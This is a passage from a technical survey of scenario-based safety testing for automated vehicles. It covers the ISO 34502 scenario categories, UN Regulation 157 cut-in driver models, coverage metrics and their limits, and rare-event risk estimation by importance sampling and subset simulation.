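JAMA contrasts this approach with PEGASUS, which it describes as sorting recorded traffic and accidents into types, so that coverage depends on the amount of data. This description is only partly fair, since PEGASUS derived its motorway types from the geometry of collisions. But those types cover only vehicle movements, and as JAMA points out, recorded trajectories often don't show why a sensor failed or a car lost its grip.

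### Where the traffic scenarios come from

The traffic scenarios in ISO 34502 combine three choices. The road can be the main carriageway, a merge zone or a departure zone. The ego vehicle can keep its lane or change lanes. Another vehicle can do one of four things:

- cut in, by moving into the ego vehicle's lane
- cut out, by leaving the lane and revealing a slower vehicle ahead
- accelerate, by coming up dangerously fast from behind
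- decelerate, by driving dangerously slowly in front

Three times two times four makes 24, which matches the count in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). The standard adds eight scenarios specific to motorcycles, which can pass other vehicles within a lane, and some generic ones for other road users and obstructions.

JAMA now lists 58 combinations because it has extended its framework to ordinary roads. Of these, 16 cover stretches without a junction, 12 cover merges, 12 cover branches, and 18 cover intersections. The increase comes mostly from oncoming, crossing and turning traffic. JAMA also lists eight pedestrian scenarios, which are not included in the 58.

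Letting the ego vehicle change lanes fills a gap in PEGASUS, which assumed steady driving. It also requires a different standard of behaviour from a cut-in, where the ADS has to respond to a danger that someone else created. When the ADS changes lanes itself, it must not force anyone else to brake sharply or swerve.

The matrix is small partly because it leaves out certain kinds of bad behaviour. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* notes the assumption that all vehicles behave reasonably, so nobody reverses or makes a U-turn on the motorway. JAMA compared its matrix with 7,567 accidents on German motorways and could place 6,787 of them, or 90%. Another 49 involved road features missing from the Japanese list. The remaining 731 included wrong-way drivers, cars parked illegally on the hard shoulder, animals and objects on the road. A careful driver knows that all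 of these occur. JAMA considers many of them difficult for an ADS to prevent and looks to law enforcement and road rules for help. Leaving them out is a decision about what to demand from the ADS and doesn't follow from the geometry of traffic.

The categories appear to fit Japanese data far better, covering 99.89% of about a million accident scenes. But this figure includes only collisions between vehicles, and the 0.11% that didn't fit were scenes whose records lacked detail. Nearly half of all the scenes fall into a single category, in which both vehicles are going straight in the same direction away from an intersection. A set of categories can cover almost every accident and still tell an engineer little about which tests to run within each category.

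### Drawing the foreseeable limit from traffic data

Researchers record traffic with instrumented cars and fixed cameras to decide which cut-ins are foreseeable. JAMA counts an episode as a cut-in if a slower car moves across from the next lane within 100 metres of the ego vehicle, in one continuous sideways movement and with no other vehicle between them. For each cut-in, software extracts both vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and the highest sideways speed.

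The largest speed differences depend on how fast the ego vehicle is going, and the speed difference is also correlated with the gap. Researchers therefore estimate how often each combination of speed difference and gap occurs. Sideways speed is only weakly related to the other values, so they estimate its probability separately and multiply it by the probability of the combination.

Suppose, for illustration, that one cut-in in 1,000 combines a gap under 10 metres with a speed difference over 30 km/h, and that one in 50 has a sideways speed above 1.5 m/s. Then about one in 50,000 has all three features. A combination counts as reasonably foreseeable if its probability is above a chosen threshold, which JAMA says should reflect what society accepts.

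That threshold matters because a case that is unforeseeable for one driver may be routine for a company that runs a fleet. If a car meets one cut-in every 10 kilometres, a case with a probability of one in 50,000 occurs on average every 500,000 kilometres. Most people will never drive that far, but a fleet of a few thousand robotaxis can cover that distance in a day.

Official rules can be a poor guide to a parameter's range. JAMA took the minimum curve radius in its basic parameter list, 380 metres, from Japanese road design rules, but maps of highways around Tokyo showed many bends with radii under 100 metres. Data can correct a range in this way once someone has chosen the scenario category. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) shows how to calculate such ranges for a given category, but leaves a method for identifying all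 foreseeable scenarios across categories to future work.

### The reference driver in a cut-in

UN Regulation 157 is a practical example of the preventable limit. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways until they ask the driver to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original text took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The 2023 text from UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, allows up to 130 km/h.

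An annex to the regulation describes a model driver who avoids collisions only by braking. In a cut-in, the model works like this:

1. The other car wanders up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and the driver thinks nothing of it.
2. Once the car goes further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk. There is a danger only if the time to collision is below two seconds.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
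4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², on a dry road.

These constants are enough to calculate which cut-ins are preventable. The table gives the smallest gap at which the model driver avoids a collision with a car that starts with its side a metre from the lane marking and drifts across at constant speed. The gap is measured when the car reaches the marking.

| Other car slower by | Drifts at 0.5 m/s | Drifts at 1 m/s | Drifts at 2 m/s |
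|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 3.0 m | 6.5 m | 8.2 m |
| 30 km/h | 6.1 m | 11.3 m | 13.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 10.2 m | 17.2 m | 20.7 m |

The calculation for the bottom right corner goes as follows. At 2 m/s, the car needs 0.31 seconds to get from the 0.375-metre point to the marking, which leaves 0.84 seconds of the driver's total delay of 1.15 seconds. The gap shrinks by 9.3 metres in that time. It shrinks by another 6.2 metres while the braking builds up and by 5.1 metres before the speeds match. (The regulation also allows slightly stronger braking, 0.85 g, once the cars fully overlap. This would reduce the required gap by half a metre at most.)

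The severe cut-in from the first section had a gap of 15 metres at this speed difference and drift, so it counts as unpreventable. Yet an ADS that detected the drift immediately could avoid the collision by braking at about 6.5 m/s². UNECE expects such cases, and the regulation requires a system to avoid any collision it safely can without causing another, so the model driver sets only a minimum.

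The main text of the regulation also contains a simpler rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, measured when the other car's tyre is 0.3 metres past the marking, exceeds 0.35 seconds plus the speed difference divided by 12 m/s². For a car 40 km/h slower, the threshold is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of 14.2 metres. If the car drifts at 1 m/s, the model driver needs a similar gap, 13.8 metres, at the same point. The rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so it does not cover the severe cut-in, where the movement has been visible for 0.65 seconds.

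The same annex contains another model driver, who anticipates collisions. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes the pair as a way to separate the accidents an ADS has to avoid from the rest. The anticipating driver prepares to brake as soon as the two cars' movements would bring them together, without waiting for 0.375 metres of drift or spending 0.4 seconds judging it. The car starts to slow down 0.75 seconds later, gently at first if there is room, and the braking never exceeds 6 m/s².

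Neither model driver can avoid the severe cut-in at 15 metres. At 18 metres, with everything else the same, the anticipating driver stops closing the gap with more than a metre left, while the driver who waits hits the other car at over 20 km/h. Under the regulation, assessors can take guidance from either model, so whether the 18-metre cut-in counts as preventable depends on which one they use. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* likewise found that the estimated chance of preventing a collision depends strongly on the choice of driver model.

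The constants also involve choices. JAMA took the 0.75 seconds from the practice of Japanese police and courts, while a World Health Organization manual uses a full second. The 0.774 g comes from drivers with safety training, whereas ordinary drivers reached only 0.689 g. The 0.4 seconds comes from a simulator experiment with 20 ordinary drivers. They took about 0.8 seconds to recognise the danger the first time and 0.4 seconds the second time, when they knew a car might cut in. With the 0.8 seconds, the 20.7 metres in the table would become 25.1, and more cut-ins would count as unpreventable.

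The model driver who waits brakes like a trained driver and watches the next lane as closely as someone who has just had a fright. This standard is high in some respects, but good drivers also anticipate trouble, as in the PEGASUS example of the slow lorry. JAMA leaves the early stages, where a driver could do this, out of its common tests, partly because it regards anticipation as an area where manufacturers compete. Regulation 157 requires anticipatory behaviour, but the cut-in calculation doesn't measure it.

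### Does the derivation fit an end-to-end model?

The three kinds of disturbance correspond closely to the perception, judgment and control parts of a modular stack. If low sun hid a car from such a system, the car would be missing from its object list. A jointly trained model does not have to separate these functions, so low sun might shift its planned path without leaving a missing object for an engineer to find.

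The Japanese framework starts from physical principles, but parts of it also rely on assumptions about the software. It divides perception errors into missed objects and detections of objects that aren't there. It also sorts some camera problems by processing stage, such as classifying an object, estimating its position and tracking it. An end-to-end model may have no separate stage for any of these.

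Defenders of the method can reply that disturbances such as a low sun or another car cutting in come from the outside world, whatever software the ego vehicle runs. ISO says an advantage of the scenario-based approach is that it depends very little on how a system works, so regulators, for example, can reuse one analysis for different systems. JAMA judges perception disturbances by whether the whole system avoids the collision, and the reference driver can serve as a benchmark for any car because the comparison is about collisions.

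This reply is right about the tests themselves, since an engineer can run an end-to-end model through every one and count the collisions, but it is less convincing about the tests the framework leaves out. To keep the number of tests manageable, JAMA lets one cause of poor visibility stand in for others that work through the same mechanism, treats cut-ins from the left and right as equivalent, and assumes that a system that handles a hidden car nearby will handle one further away. These shortcuts make sense for optics and braking distances, but for a trained network their validity also depends on the training data. A model trained on thousands of foggy mornings and very little spray from lorries may handle fog but not spray, even if both reduce contrast by the same amount. A learned detector in a modular stack can have this problem too, but engineers can at least test it separately.

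The scenario-based analysis in ISO 34502 covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but leaves out weaknesses specific to an implementation. The standard's example of such a weakness is a machine-learning algorithm that fails to classify an object correctly. A separate analysis, which starts from the system's design, is meant to find these weaknesses. In a modular stack, that analysis can examine how each part might fail at its specified job. An end-to-end model has few parts with a specified job, so there is much less for this analysis to examine.

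## How can coverage of a scenario space be measured?

Engineers can measure coverage by counting how many of the scenarios in a catalogue they have tested. For example, a team that has tested 18 of the 24 traffic scenarios in ISO 34502 can report 75% coverage. But people in this field also use "coverage" for at least three other counts, and the same tests can score 100% on one count and almost nothing on another.

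| What the figure covers | Counting rule |
|---|---|
| Scenario types | Types with at least one test ÷ types in the catalogue |
| Parameter values within a type | Grid cells with at least one test ÷ all cells in the grid |
| ODD conditions | Combinations of type and condition with enough tests ÷ all such combinations |
| Behaviour during the tests | Different behaviours observed ÷ behaviours on a list drawn up beforehand |

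Suppose the team runs each of the 24 scenarios once, on a dry afternoon, and its only cut-in is the mild one from the first section. It has covered every scenario type, but only one of the 10,000 cells in a grid with ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters. It has tested nothing at night or in the rain, and if the ADS always responded by braking gently, the team has seen only one behaviour. All four rules count tests whether or not the ADS passed them, so a system that crashes in all 24 scenarios still has 100% type coverage.

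### Types, values, conditions and behaviour

Type coverage is the easiest to calculate, but a type that nobody put in the catalogue can't lower the score. (Estimating how many types are still missing takes other methods and a lot of fleet data.) De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, proposed a check that starts from recorded traffic instead:

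Time coverage = moments that belong to at least one listed type ÷ all recorded moments

A test of this measure used HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle in turn. The ten scenario types accounted for about 75% of the recorded moments. A related measure, the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario, reached 100% only for vehicles less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It fell sharply when vehicles in other lanes were included, partly because none of the ten types has a role for a car two lanes away.

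For parameter values, engineers divide each range into steps, which turns the logical scenario into a grid:

Value coverage = cells with at least one test ÷ (k₁ × k₂ × … × k_d)

Here d is the number of parameters and k₁ to k_d are the numbers of steps. The formula needs a fixed number of parameters, which a logical scenario has by definition, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025). An abstract scenario is a set of constraints, such as "at some point another vehicle cuts in". It can leave the number of vehicles open, and in that case there is no grid to fill. But Neurohr and colleagues find abstract scenarios better suited to recognising a situation in a recording, and measuring type coverage of recorded traffic depends on such recognition.

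Some researchers measure coverage as an area instead of counting cells. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) plots tests on a plane built from the features that most affect whether a scenario is dangerous, then divides the area the tests occupy by the area they could occupy. Coverage was about 50% (18.40 ÷ 36.79) for one set of tests and about 33% for another.

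For ODD conditions, de Gelder and colleagues attach tags to scenarios, such as "rain" or "truck nearby", and count how often each tag occurs with each type:

Tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of types)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios of type C that carry tag L, and n is the number engineers want for each combination. The minimum in the formula caps each count at n, so a thousand cut-ins in sunshine can't make up for missing ones in snow. On the HighD dataset, with 18 tags that describe the surrounding vehicles, coverage was 100% for n = 10. Coverage calculated from the published counts is about 97% for n = 100 and 88% for n = 1,000. The rarest combination, in which another car moves to the right while the ego vehicle is changing lanes, occurred only 12 times.

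*What Did I Learn?* (2025) similarly counts how many examples of each kind of road appear in a learned planner's training data. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) instead rates scenario-generation tools on six aspects, including road types and traffic rules, and averages the marks. A tool with full marks on five aspects and the lowest mark for pedestrians and cyclists would still score 85 out of 100.

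Behaviour coverage depends on what happened during the run. For a cut-in, the list of possible responses might be braking gently, braking hard, changing lanes and not reacting. A thousand cut-ins that all end in gentle braking cover a quarter of that list. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) avoids the need for such a list. It combines sensor readings with the vehicle's speed and dynamics to work out which part of the surroundings could affect the vehicle, then simplifies the shape of that region. Two tests with the same simplified shape probably exercise the same behaviour, so they count as one.

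### Ten parameters with ten values each

The PEGASUS scenario of a traffic jam on a curve had ten parameters. If engineers try ten values of each, there are 10¹⁰ concrete scenarios, and a million tests would cover 0.01% of them. At one second per simulation, running them all would take about 317 years. A thousand computers would finish in under four months, but an eleventh parameter would raise that to more than three years.

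Combinatorial testing covers smaller combinations of parameter values instead of every full combination. In its pairwise form, each pair of values from two different parameters must occur together in at least one test. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 parameter pairs, and each of these has 100 combinations of values, or 4,500 in total. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 100 tests are needed.

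No set of exactly 100 tests achieves this for ten parameters, but 121 tests are enough and take two minutes to run. One way to build them is to number the parameters, and the values of each parameter, from 0 to 9, and to label each test with a different pair of whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 10. In each test, parameter i takes the value whose number is the remainder when a + i × b is divided by 11. If the remainder is 10, any of the ten values will do. Because 11 is prime, every combination of values for any two parameters appears in at least one test.

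Engineers can also require all combinations of three values, which takes at least 1,000 tests, or of four, which takes at least 10,000. Mühlenstädt and Bause report that coverage arguments usually deal with single factors, or with interactions between two or perhaps three.

Pairwise testing assumes that two parameter values are enough to trigger a failure. The model driver in UN Regulation 157 shows how this assumption can fail. When a car cuts in 15 metres ahead, this driver avoids a collision if the car is 40 km/h slower and drifts across at 0.5 m/s, or if it is 30 km/h slower and drifts at 2 m/s, but crashes if the car is 40 km/h slower and drifts at 2 m/s. This failure requires a particular combination of gap, speed difference and drift speed, and a set of 121 tests can include at most 121 of the 1,000 combinations of those three parameters.

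The pairwise set would still reveal that this driver can crash, because one pair of values, a 5-metre gap and a car that is 40 km/h slower, causes a collision at every drift speed in the earlier table. In this example, shortening the gap only makes the cut-in harder, so the failures form one large region that is difficult to miss. Braking distances tend to follow this pattern. A trained network might instead fail at an isolated combination of sun angle, lorry colour and road curvature, which pairwise testing could easily miss.

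The second assumption is that one value can stand for its neighbours. Hawkins and Alexander (2019) call this a uniformity hypothesis in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, meaning that every situation in a cell triggers the same faults. If the cells for the gap are 8 metres wide, one test at 12 metres has to represent every gap from 8 to 16 metres, but the model driver's result can change within that range.

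### Graphs and learned labels

Grids work poorly for busy streets because each additional vehicle adds its own parameters. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead represent each moment of traffic as a graph. Every road user is a node, and a link between two of them records whether one is leading, following, alongside or oncoming, and how far away it is. They drew 18 small graphs by hand for familiar patterns, such as a cut-in or a line of cars at an intersection, and used software to search for them in the larger graphs. A scene with fifteen cars can contain several patterns at once, and nobody has to decide in advance which cars matter.

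They used this to compare 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset recorded in six US cities, with 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. Overall, the 18 patterns covered 62% of the nodes. A car leaving its lane at an intersection and revealing a slower one ahead appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulated scenes (42.3%) than in the real ones (31.8%). Some gaps were only in the parameters. For example, both datasets contained a leading car with another car alongside, but in the simulator too few of the cars alongside drove at 12 to 15 m/s.

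This gives anyone building a set of simulated tests a specific list of what to add, but people still have to define the patterns on that list. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes end up close together. Engineers could then look for real scenes with no simulated scene nearby, without defining any patterns first. The network's only input is still the graph, which mainly contains the types, speeds and relative positions of road users, so a low sun or a dirty camera would not change the result.

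In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) set out to use a fleet's sensor data to find which of 68 kinds of traffic conflict it had already met. The kinds come from SHRP2, a large US study of everyday driving, and include rear-end conflicts and turns across another vehicle's path. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a ten-second scene, so they trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 scenes labeled by a mostly automated tool, then used the model to label 80,000 more. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from the internal features that the vehicle's perception software already computes.

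On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT scored 0.80 and the large model 0.84 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model. SCOUT did worst on turning vehicles, where it missed 28% of the conflicts.

Such errors matter more for coverage than the average score suggests. A labeller that wrongly reports a conflict type in one scene out of 10,000 will report it about nine times in a fleet's 90,000 scenes, so the type counts as covered even if it never occurred. SCOUT may also share the blind spots of the vehicle it monitors, because it works from the same features. If those features contain no trace of a motorcycle, SCOUT can't report a conflict with it. Yildiz and colleagues did not test whether the conflict types with few examples were the ones where the vehicle failed.

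SCOUT does not need an object list, so engineers could try the same approach on the internal features of an end-to-end model. However, the 68 labels would still be categories of conflict defined by people.

### The same tests, a different percentage

All these figures divide by something that people chose. Suppose an engineer describes cut-ins by side (left or right), gap (short or long) and light (day or night), and runs four tests:

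- from the left, short gap, day
- from the left, long gap, night
- from the right, short gap, night
- from the right, long gap, day

| Description | Possible combinations | Combinations tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, gap and light | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Left and right merged into one type | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Light dropped | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Side, gap and light, counted in pairs of values | 12 | 12 | 100% |
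| Wet or dry road added (all four tests on a dry road) | 16 | 4 | 25% |

The engineer can double the measured coverage by merging two types or dropping a parameter, without running another test, and may do so in good faith. The Japanese framework behind ISO 34502 treats cut-ins from the left and right as equivalent, so its users would count roughly as in the second row. The merger is reasonable if the ADS responds in the same way on both sides. But if its left-hand camera is weak in the dark and it fails only when a car cuts in close from the left at night, all four tests miss the failure, and three of the five rows still show 100%.

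Even with many thousands of tests, measured coverage can depend heavily on how detailed the scenario description is. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) divided drives in the CARLA simulator into 113,767 segments and sorted them into classes. With a description limited to the road and the traffic infrastructure, the first 12,233 segments reached 100% coverage. With the full description, all 113,767 segments covered only 26% of the classes, leaving 3,702 empty. Many of the empty classes may be very rare, and there are too many to check by hand.

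De Gelder and colleagues could have raised their 75% time coverage just as easily. No vehicle fitted any of the ten types in the remaining moments, and they point out that adding an eleventh, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would bring coverage to 100%. A single type called "driving on a motorway" would also achieve 100%, but it would be useless for choosing tests. False detections can also raise the figure, because moments wrongly labelled as cut-ins count as covered.

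Improving one of the two kinds of coverage can lower the other. Adding rare scenario types accounts for more of the recorded traffic, but tag coverage tends to fall because each new type needs its own examples in every condition. A team that reports only one kind can choose whichever gives the better result.

When software groups similar scenarios into clusters, engineers still choose the features that describe each scenario. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of methods for finding dangerous situations, notes that the clusters represent the whole space only if those features are complete. If engineers leave out road friction, for example, the clusters will not reflect differences in it.

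A coverage figure is therefore most useful for comparing two sets of tests under the same description of the scenario space, or for finding cells that no test covers. If a company reports "95% coverage" without its list of types, parameters and steps, outsiders can conclude very little from it.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Hawkins and Alexander built a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a small road network, and planted faults in its software, such as halving the range at which it could detect road markings. They described each situation by three distances, each divided into six levels, which gave 216 possible combinations, or cells. A method that ran a test only if it filled an empty cell covered about 170 cells (around 80%), while random testing covered about 78 (36%) in the same computing time.

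The method guided by coverage achieved more than twice the coverage of the other method but was only very slightly better at finding faults. Hawkins and Alexander expect a larger benefit for more mature software, which is plausible because they used only the seven planted faults that were fairly easy to trigger, and random tests find easy faults too. Their three distances were also convenient to program rather than likely causes of failure.

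Other researchers report better results. Hildebrandt and colleagues tried PhysCov on two automated vehicles in two simulators and found a high positive correlation between coverage and the number of crashes. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, found a strong correlation between their own measures and the number of bugs that simulated tests revealed, and say that earlier measures correlate only weakly with finding faults. Both groups evaluated measures they had designed. Such correlations also need careful interpretation, because a larger set of tests will usually cover more and find more failures whatever the measure. Hawkins and Alexander avoid this problem by fixing the computing time in their comparison.

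High coverage can be a sign of wasted effort. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians beside a two-lane road and measured how many different situations and actions they produced. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians that moved at random had very high coverage, but with one pedestrian on the road, only 3.8% of their tests were interesting, compared with 16.0% for pedestrians that had learned by trial and error to get in the way. The trained pedestrians had lower coverage partly because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, which left them less time to produce new situations. The study did not record whether the car passed the tests.

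Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, show what happens when engineers select tests for coverage alone. They had 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. Only 230 were genuine failures of the driving system, and 690 were artefacts, of the kind that a broken road link in the simulator's map can cause. (Artefacts are a bigger worry when a neural network generates the whole test world.) They measured coverage by a weighted mix of single categories and pairs, and picked 100 events in several ways:

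| How they picked 100 events | Coverage | Genuine failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| For coverage only | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| For risk only | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| For coverage, risk and realism together, avoiding repeats and artefacts | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage did no better than chance. Of the 1,219 events, 230 were genuine failures, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 19 on average. Selecting for risk looks far better, but a hundred failures from a narrow part of the space may all be the same fault. Coverage seems most useful here as a second criterion that keeps the failures varied. The task was also easier than real testing, since the events had already happened and each had a risk score.

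All of these results come from simulations. None of the studies compares coverage with crashes on the road. Such a comparison would be hard to arrange because it would require several automated driving systems with different levels of coverage under the same description of the scenario space, each with enough mileage to show a difference in safety.

Companies still have to decide when to stop testing. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. Some use coverage measures to decide whether to test more, but they also rely on experience when the boundary is unclear, and time and money sometimes determine when testing stops. The UN assessment framework requires test scenarios to cover the ODD adequately, but de Gelder and colleagues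 leave the question of what percentage is adequate to future work.

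## When do scenario results support a claim about overall risk?

A coverage percentage leaves out how often each scenario happens on the road and how often the ADS fails in it. A claim about risk needs both figures, for every type of situation the vehicle may meet:

Crash rate = Σ eᵢ × pᵢ (types in the catalogue) + Σ eⱼ × pⱼ (types missing from it)

Here e is exposure, the number of times a scenario type occurs per kilometre, and p is the probability that the ADS crashes when that type occurs. The first sum is Hungar's insurance calculation from PEGASUS without the severity term, which is omitted because the sum counts only serious crashes. As in Hungar's calculation, the scenario types must not overlap.

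Engineers estimate exposure from recorded traffic. If cars recorded 100,000 cut-ins over a million kilometres, the exposure is one per 10 kilometres. Engineers estimate p from tests, but they can't use the share of failed tests as p if they deliberately chose hard cases. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) therefore requires a probability for each concrete scenario, which is how often its exact parameter values occur when that type of scenario occurs. If the ADS fails only in concrete scenarios that together make up one in a million cut-ins, p is one in a million, even if the ADS failed half the tests.

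The same proposal sets a tolerable crash rate that no single functional scenario may exceed. This limit has to be well below the overall target. If 24 scenario types each stay just under one serious crash per 100 million kilometres, the total can still be nearly 24 serious crashes over the same distance.

In 2021, de Gelder and colleagues did this kind of calculation for an example system. They estimated exposure from recorded driving, simulated the system's responses and added up the expected harm. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) that the exposure figures came from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route. The simulations also included two conditions that can trigger failures, but did not account for how often those conditions occur.

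All of this concerns the first sum. The second sum covers scenario types that nobody has listed, so testers can't work through them one by one.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, which covers design weaknesses under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), makes a similar division. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's goal as minimising the set that is both unknown and hazardous. Developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that unknown scenarios need statistical testing, and the standard's recommended methods include long-term fleet tests.

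Not all unknown scenarios belong to the second sum. For example, a cut-in with the sun at a particular low angle may be unknown and hazardous even though every catalogue contains cut-ins.

An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to turn an acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of the behaviour that causes it, which is easier to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, and that this may cause at most one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. Another car is close enough behind to be at risk in 10% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those, and 20% of the collisions cause a serious injury. One false braking in a thousand therefore causes a serious injury, so the system may brake for no reason at most once per 100,000 kilometres. By the rule of three, testers can check that with 300,000 kilometres free of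 false braking, instead of 300 million kilometres free of injuries.

Putze and colleagues find three faults in this calculation. Each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, not only on the step before. Several kinds of behaviour can cause the same injury, so their contributions have to be added. And the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they may depend on the system under test. Their replacement adds up every combination of a triggering condition, a hazardous behaviour and a hazardous event:

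P(harm) ≤ Σ P(trigger) × P(behaviour | trigger) × P(event | behaviour, trigger) × P(harm | event, behaviour, trigger)

One example is a truck with plates of ice on its roof. An automated driving system behind it may follow too closely because it doesn't detect the ice, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls. Either error can injure the passengers, so a limit on such injuries has to cover both.

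The formula assumes that harm arises only through combinations that engineers have already identified. It refines the first sum but still omits the second.

### Estimating a very small failure probability

The obvious way to estimate p for cut-ins is to draw them at random from the real distribution, simulate them and count the crashes. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of runs this takes. Estimating p to within 20% at 80% confidence requires about 41/p runs, enough to produce about 41 crashes.

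Suppose the target is at most one serious crash per 100 million kilometres, and cut-ins are allowed to account for a tenth of that. If a cut-in happens every 10 kilometres, the probability p that it leads to a serious crash can be at most one in 100 million. Measuring a probability that small takes about 4 billion simulated cut-ins. If each lasts ten seconds and the simulator runs in real time, the simulations take about 1,300 years of computing for one scenario type and one version of the software.

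**Importance sampling** gets round this by simulating dangerous cases far more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate for the difference. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 has a gap below 5 metres, and the ADS crashes in 2% of those and in no other cut-ins. The true value of p is then two in a million.

1. Engineers choose a new distribution in which dangerous values are common. Here, half the gaps are below 5 metres.
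2. They draw 10,000 cut-ins from it and simulate them. About 5,000 have short gaps, and about 100 end in a crash.
3. They give each crash a weight, which is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the new distribution. For a short gap, that is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of runs: 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 gives two in a million.

Random sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce the same 100 crashes.

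Zhao and colleagues applied this to cut-ins recorded by 98 cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They described each cut-in by three variables: the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. The vehicle under test was a simple model with cruise control and emergency braking, based on a 2011 Volvo. To find a good sampling distribution, they simulated 500 cut-ins, shifted the distribution towards the ones that ended in crashes, and repeated this several times. Estimating the crash rate then took about 4,020 simulated miles, where ordinary driving would have taken 47.1 million, about 11,700 times as many.

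Part of the speed-up came from simulating only the cut-ins and skipping the uneventful miles between them, as any scenario-based method does. For conflicts, in which the vehicle merely got too close to the other car, the overall speed-up was about 2,770. Skipping the uneventful miles contributed a factor of about 170. Importance sampling contributed the remaining factor of 16 by cutting the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364. It helps more when the event is rarer, as crashes are.

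**Subset simulation** doesn't require engineers to pick a new distribution in advance. It approaches the rare event in stages:

1. Software draws, say, 1,000 cut-ins from real traffic, simulates them and scores each by how close it came to a crash.
2. It keeps the most dangerous 100. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
3. It makes small random changes to those 100 cut-ins. It rejects any change that drops the score below the threshold, and favours values that are common in real traffic. It continues until it has 1,000 cut-ins beyond the threshold.
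4. It again keeps the most dangerous tenth, sets a new threshold and repeats the process until the threshold is an actual crash.
5. It multiplies the shares. Six stages of one tenth each give a probability of one in a million.

This takes about 6,000 runs, compared with tens of millions for random sampling. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so a failure ten times rarer adds only one more stage. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that if the thresholds are too far apart, each stage becomes a rare-event problem of its own, and if they are too close, there are too many stages. The altered cut-ins resemble the ones they came from, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent draws.

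*Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar and colleagues, 2025) applied subset simulation to cut-ins. It used a score that combines how hard the car must brake with the speed of any collision, which made it possible to estimate the probabilities of several levels of injury at once. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) consulted 21 practitioners at a car company, who said that they already used subset simulation but that scenarios with many parameters limited it.

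Both methods need rough information about which scenarios are dangerous. Suppose the ADS in the importance sampling example has a second fault, which makes it crash in one of every 100,000 cut-ins with a longer gap because of a particular mix of light and paint colour. The true value of p is now 12 in a million. But only 5,000 of the simulated cut-ins have longer gaps, so there is a 95% chance that none of them reveals the fault. The engineers would then report two in a million, a sixth of the true value, and their confidence interval would show no sign of the error. Subset simulation can go wrong in the same way, because its first stage discards cut-ins with long gaps if their scores are low. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) develops a variant for systems with several separate failure regions, but any such method still has to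 find a region before it can sample from it.

### One missing type

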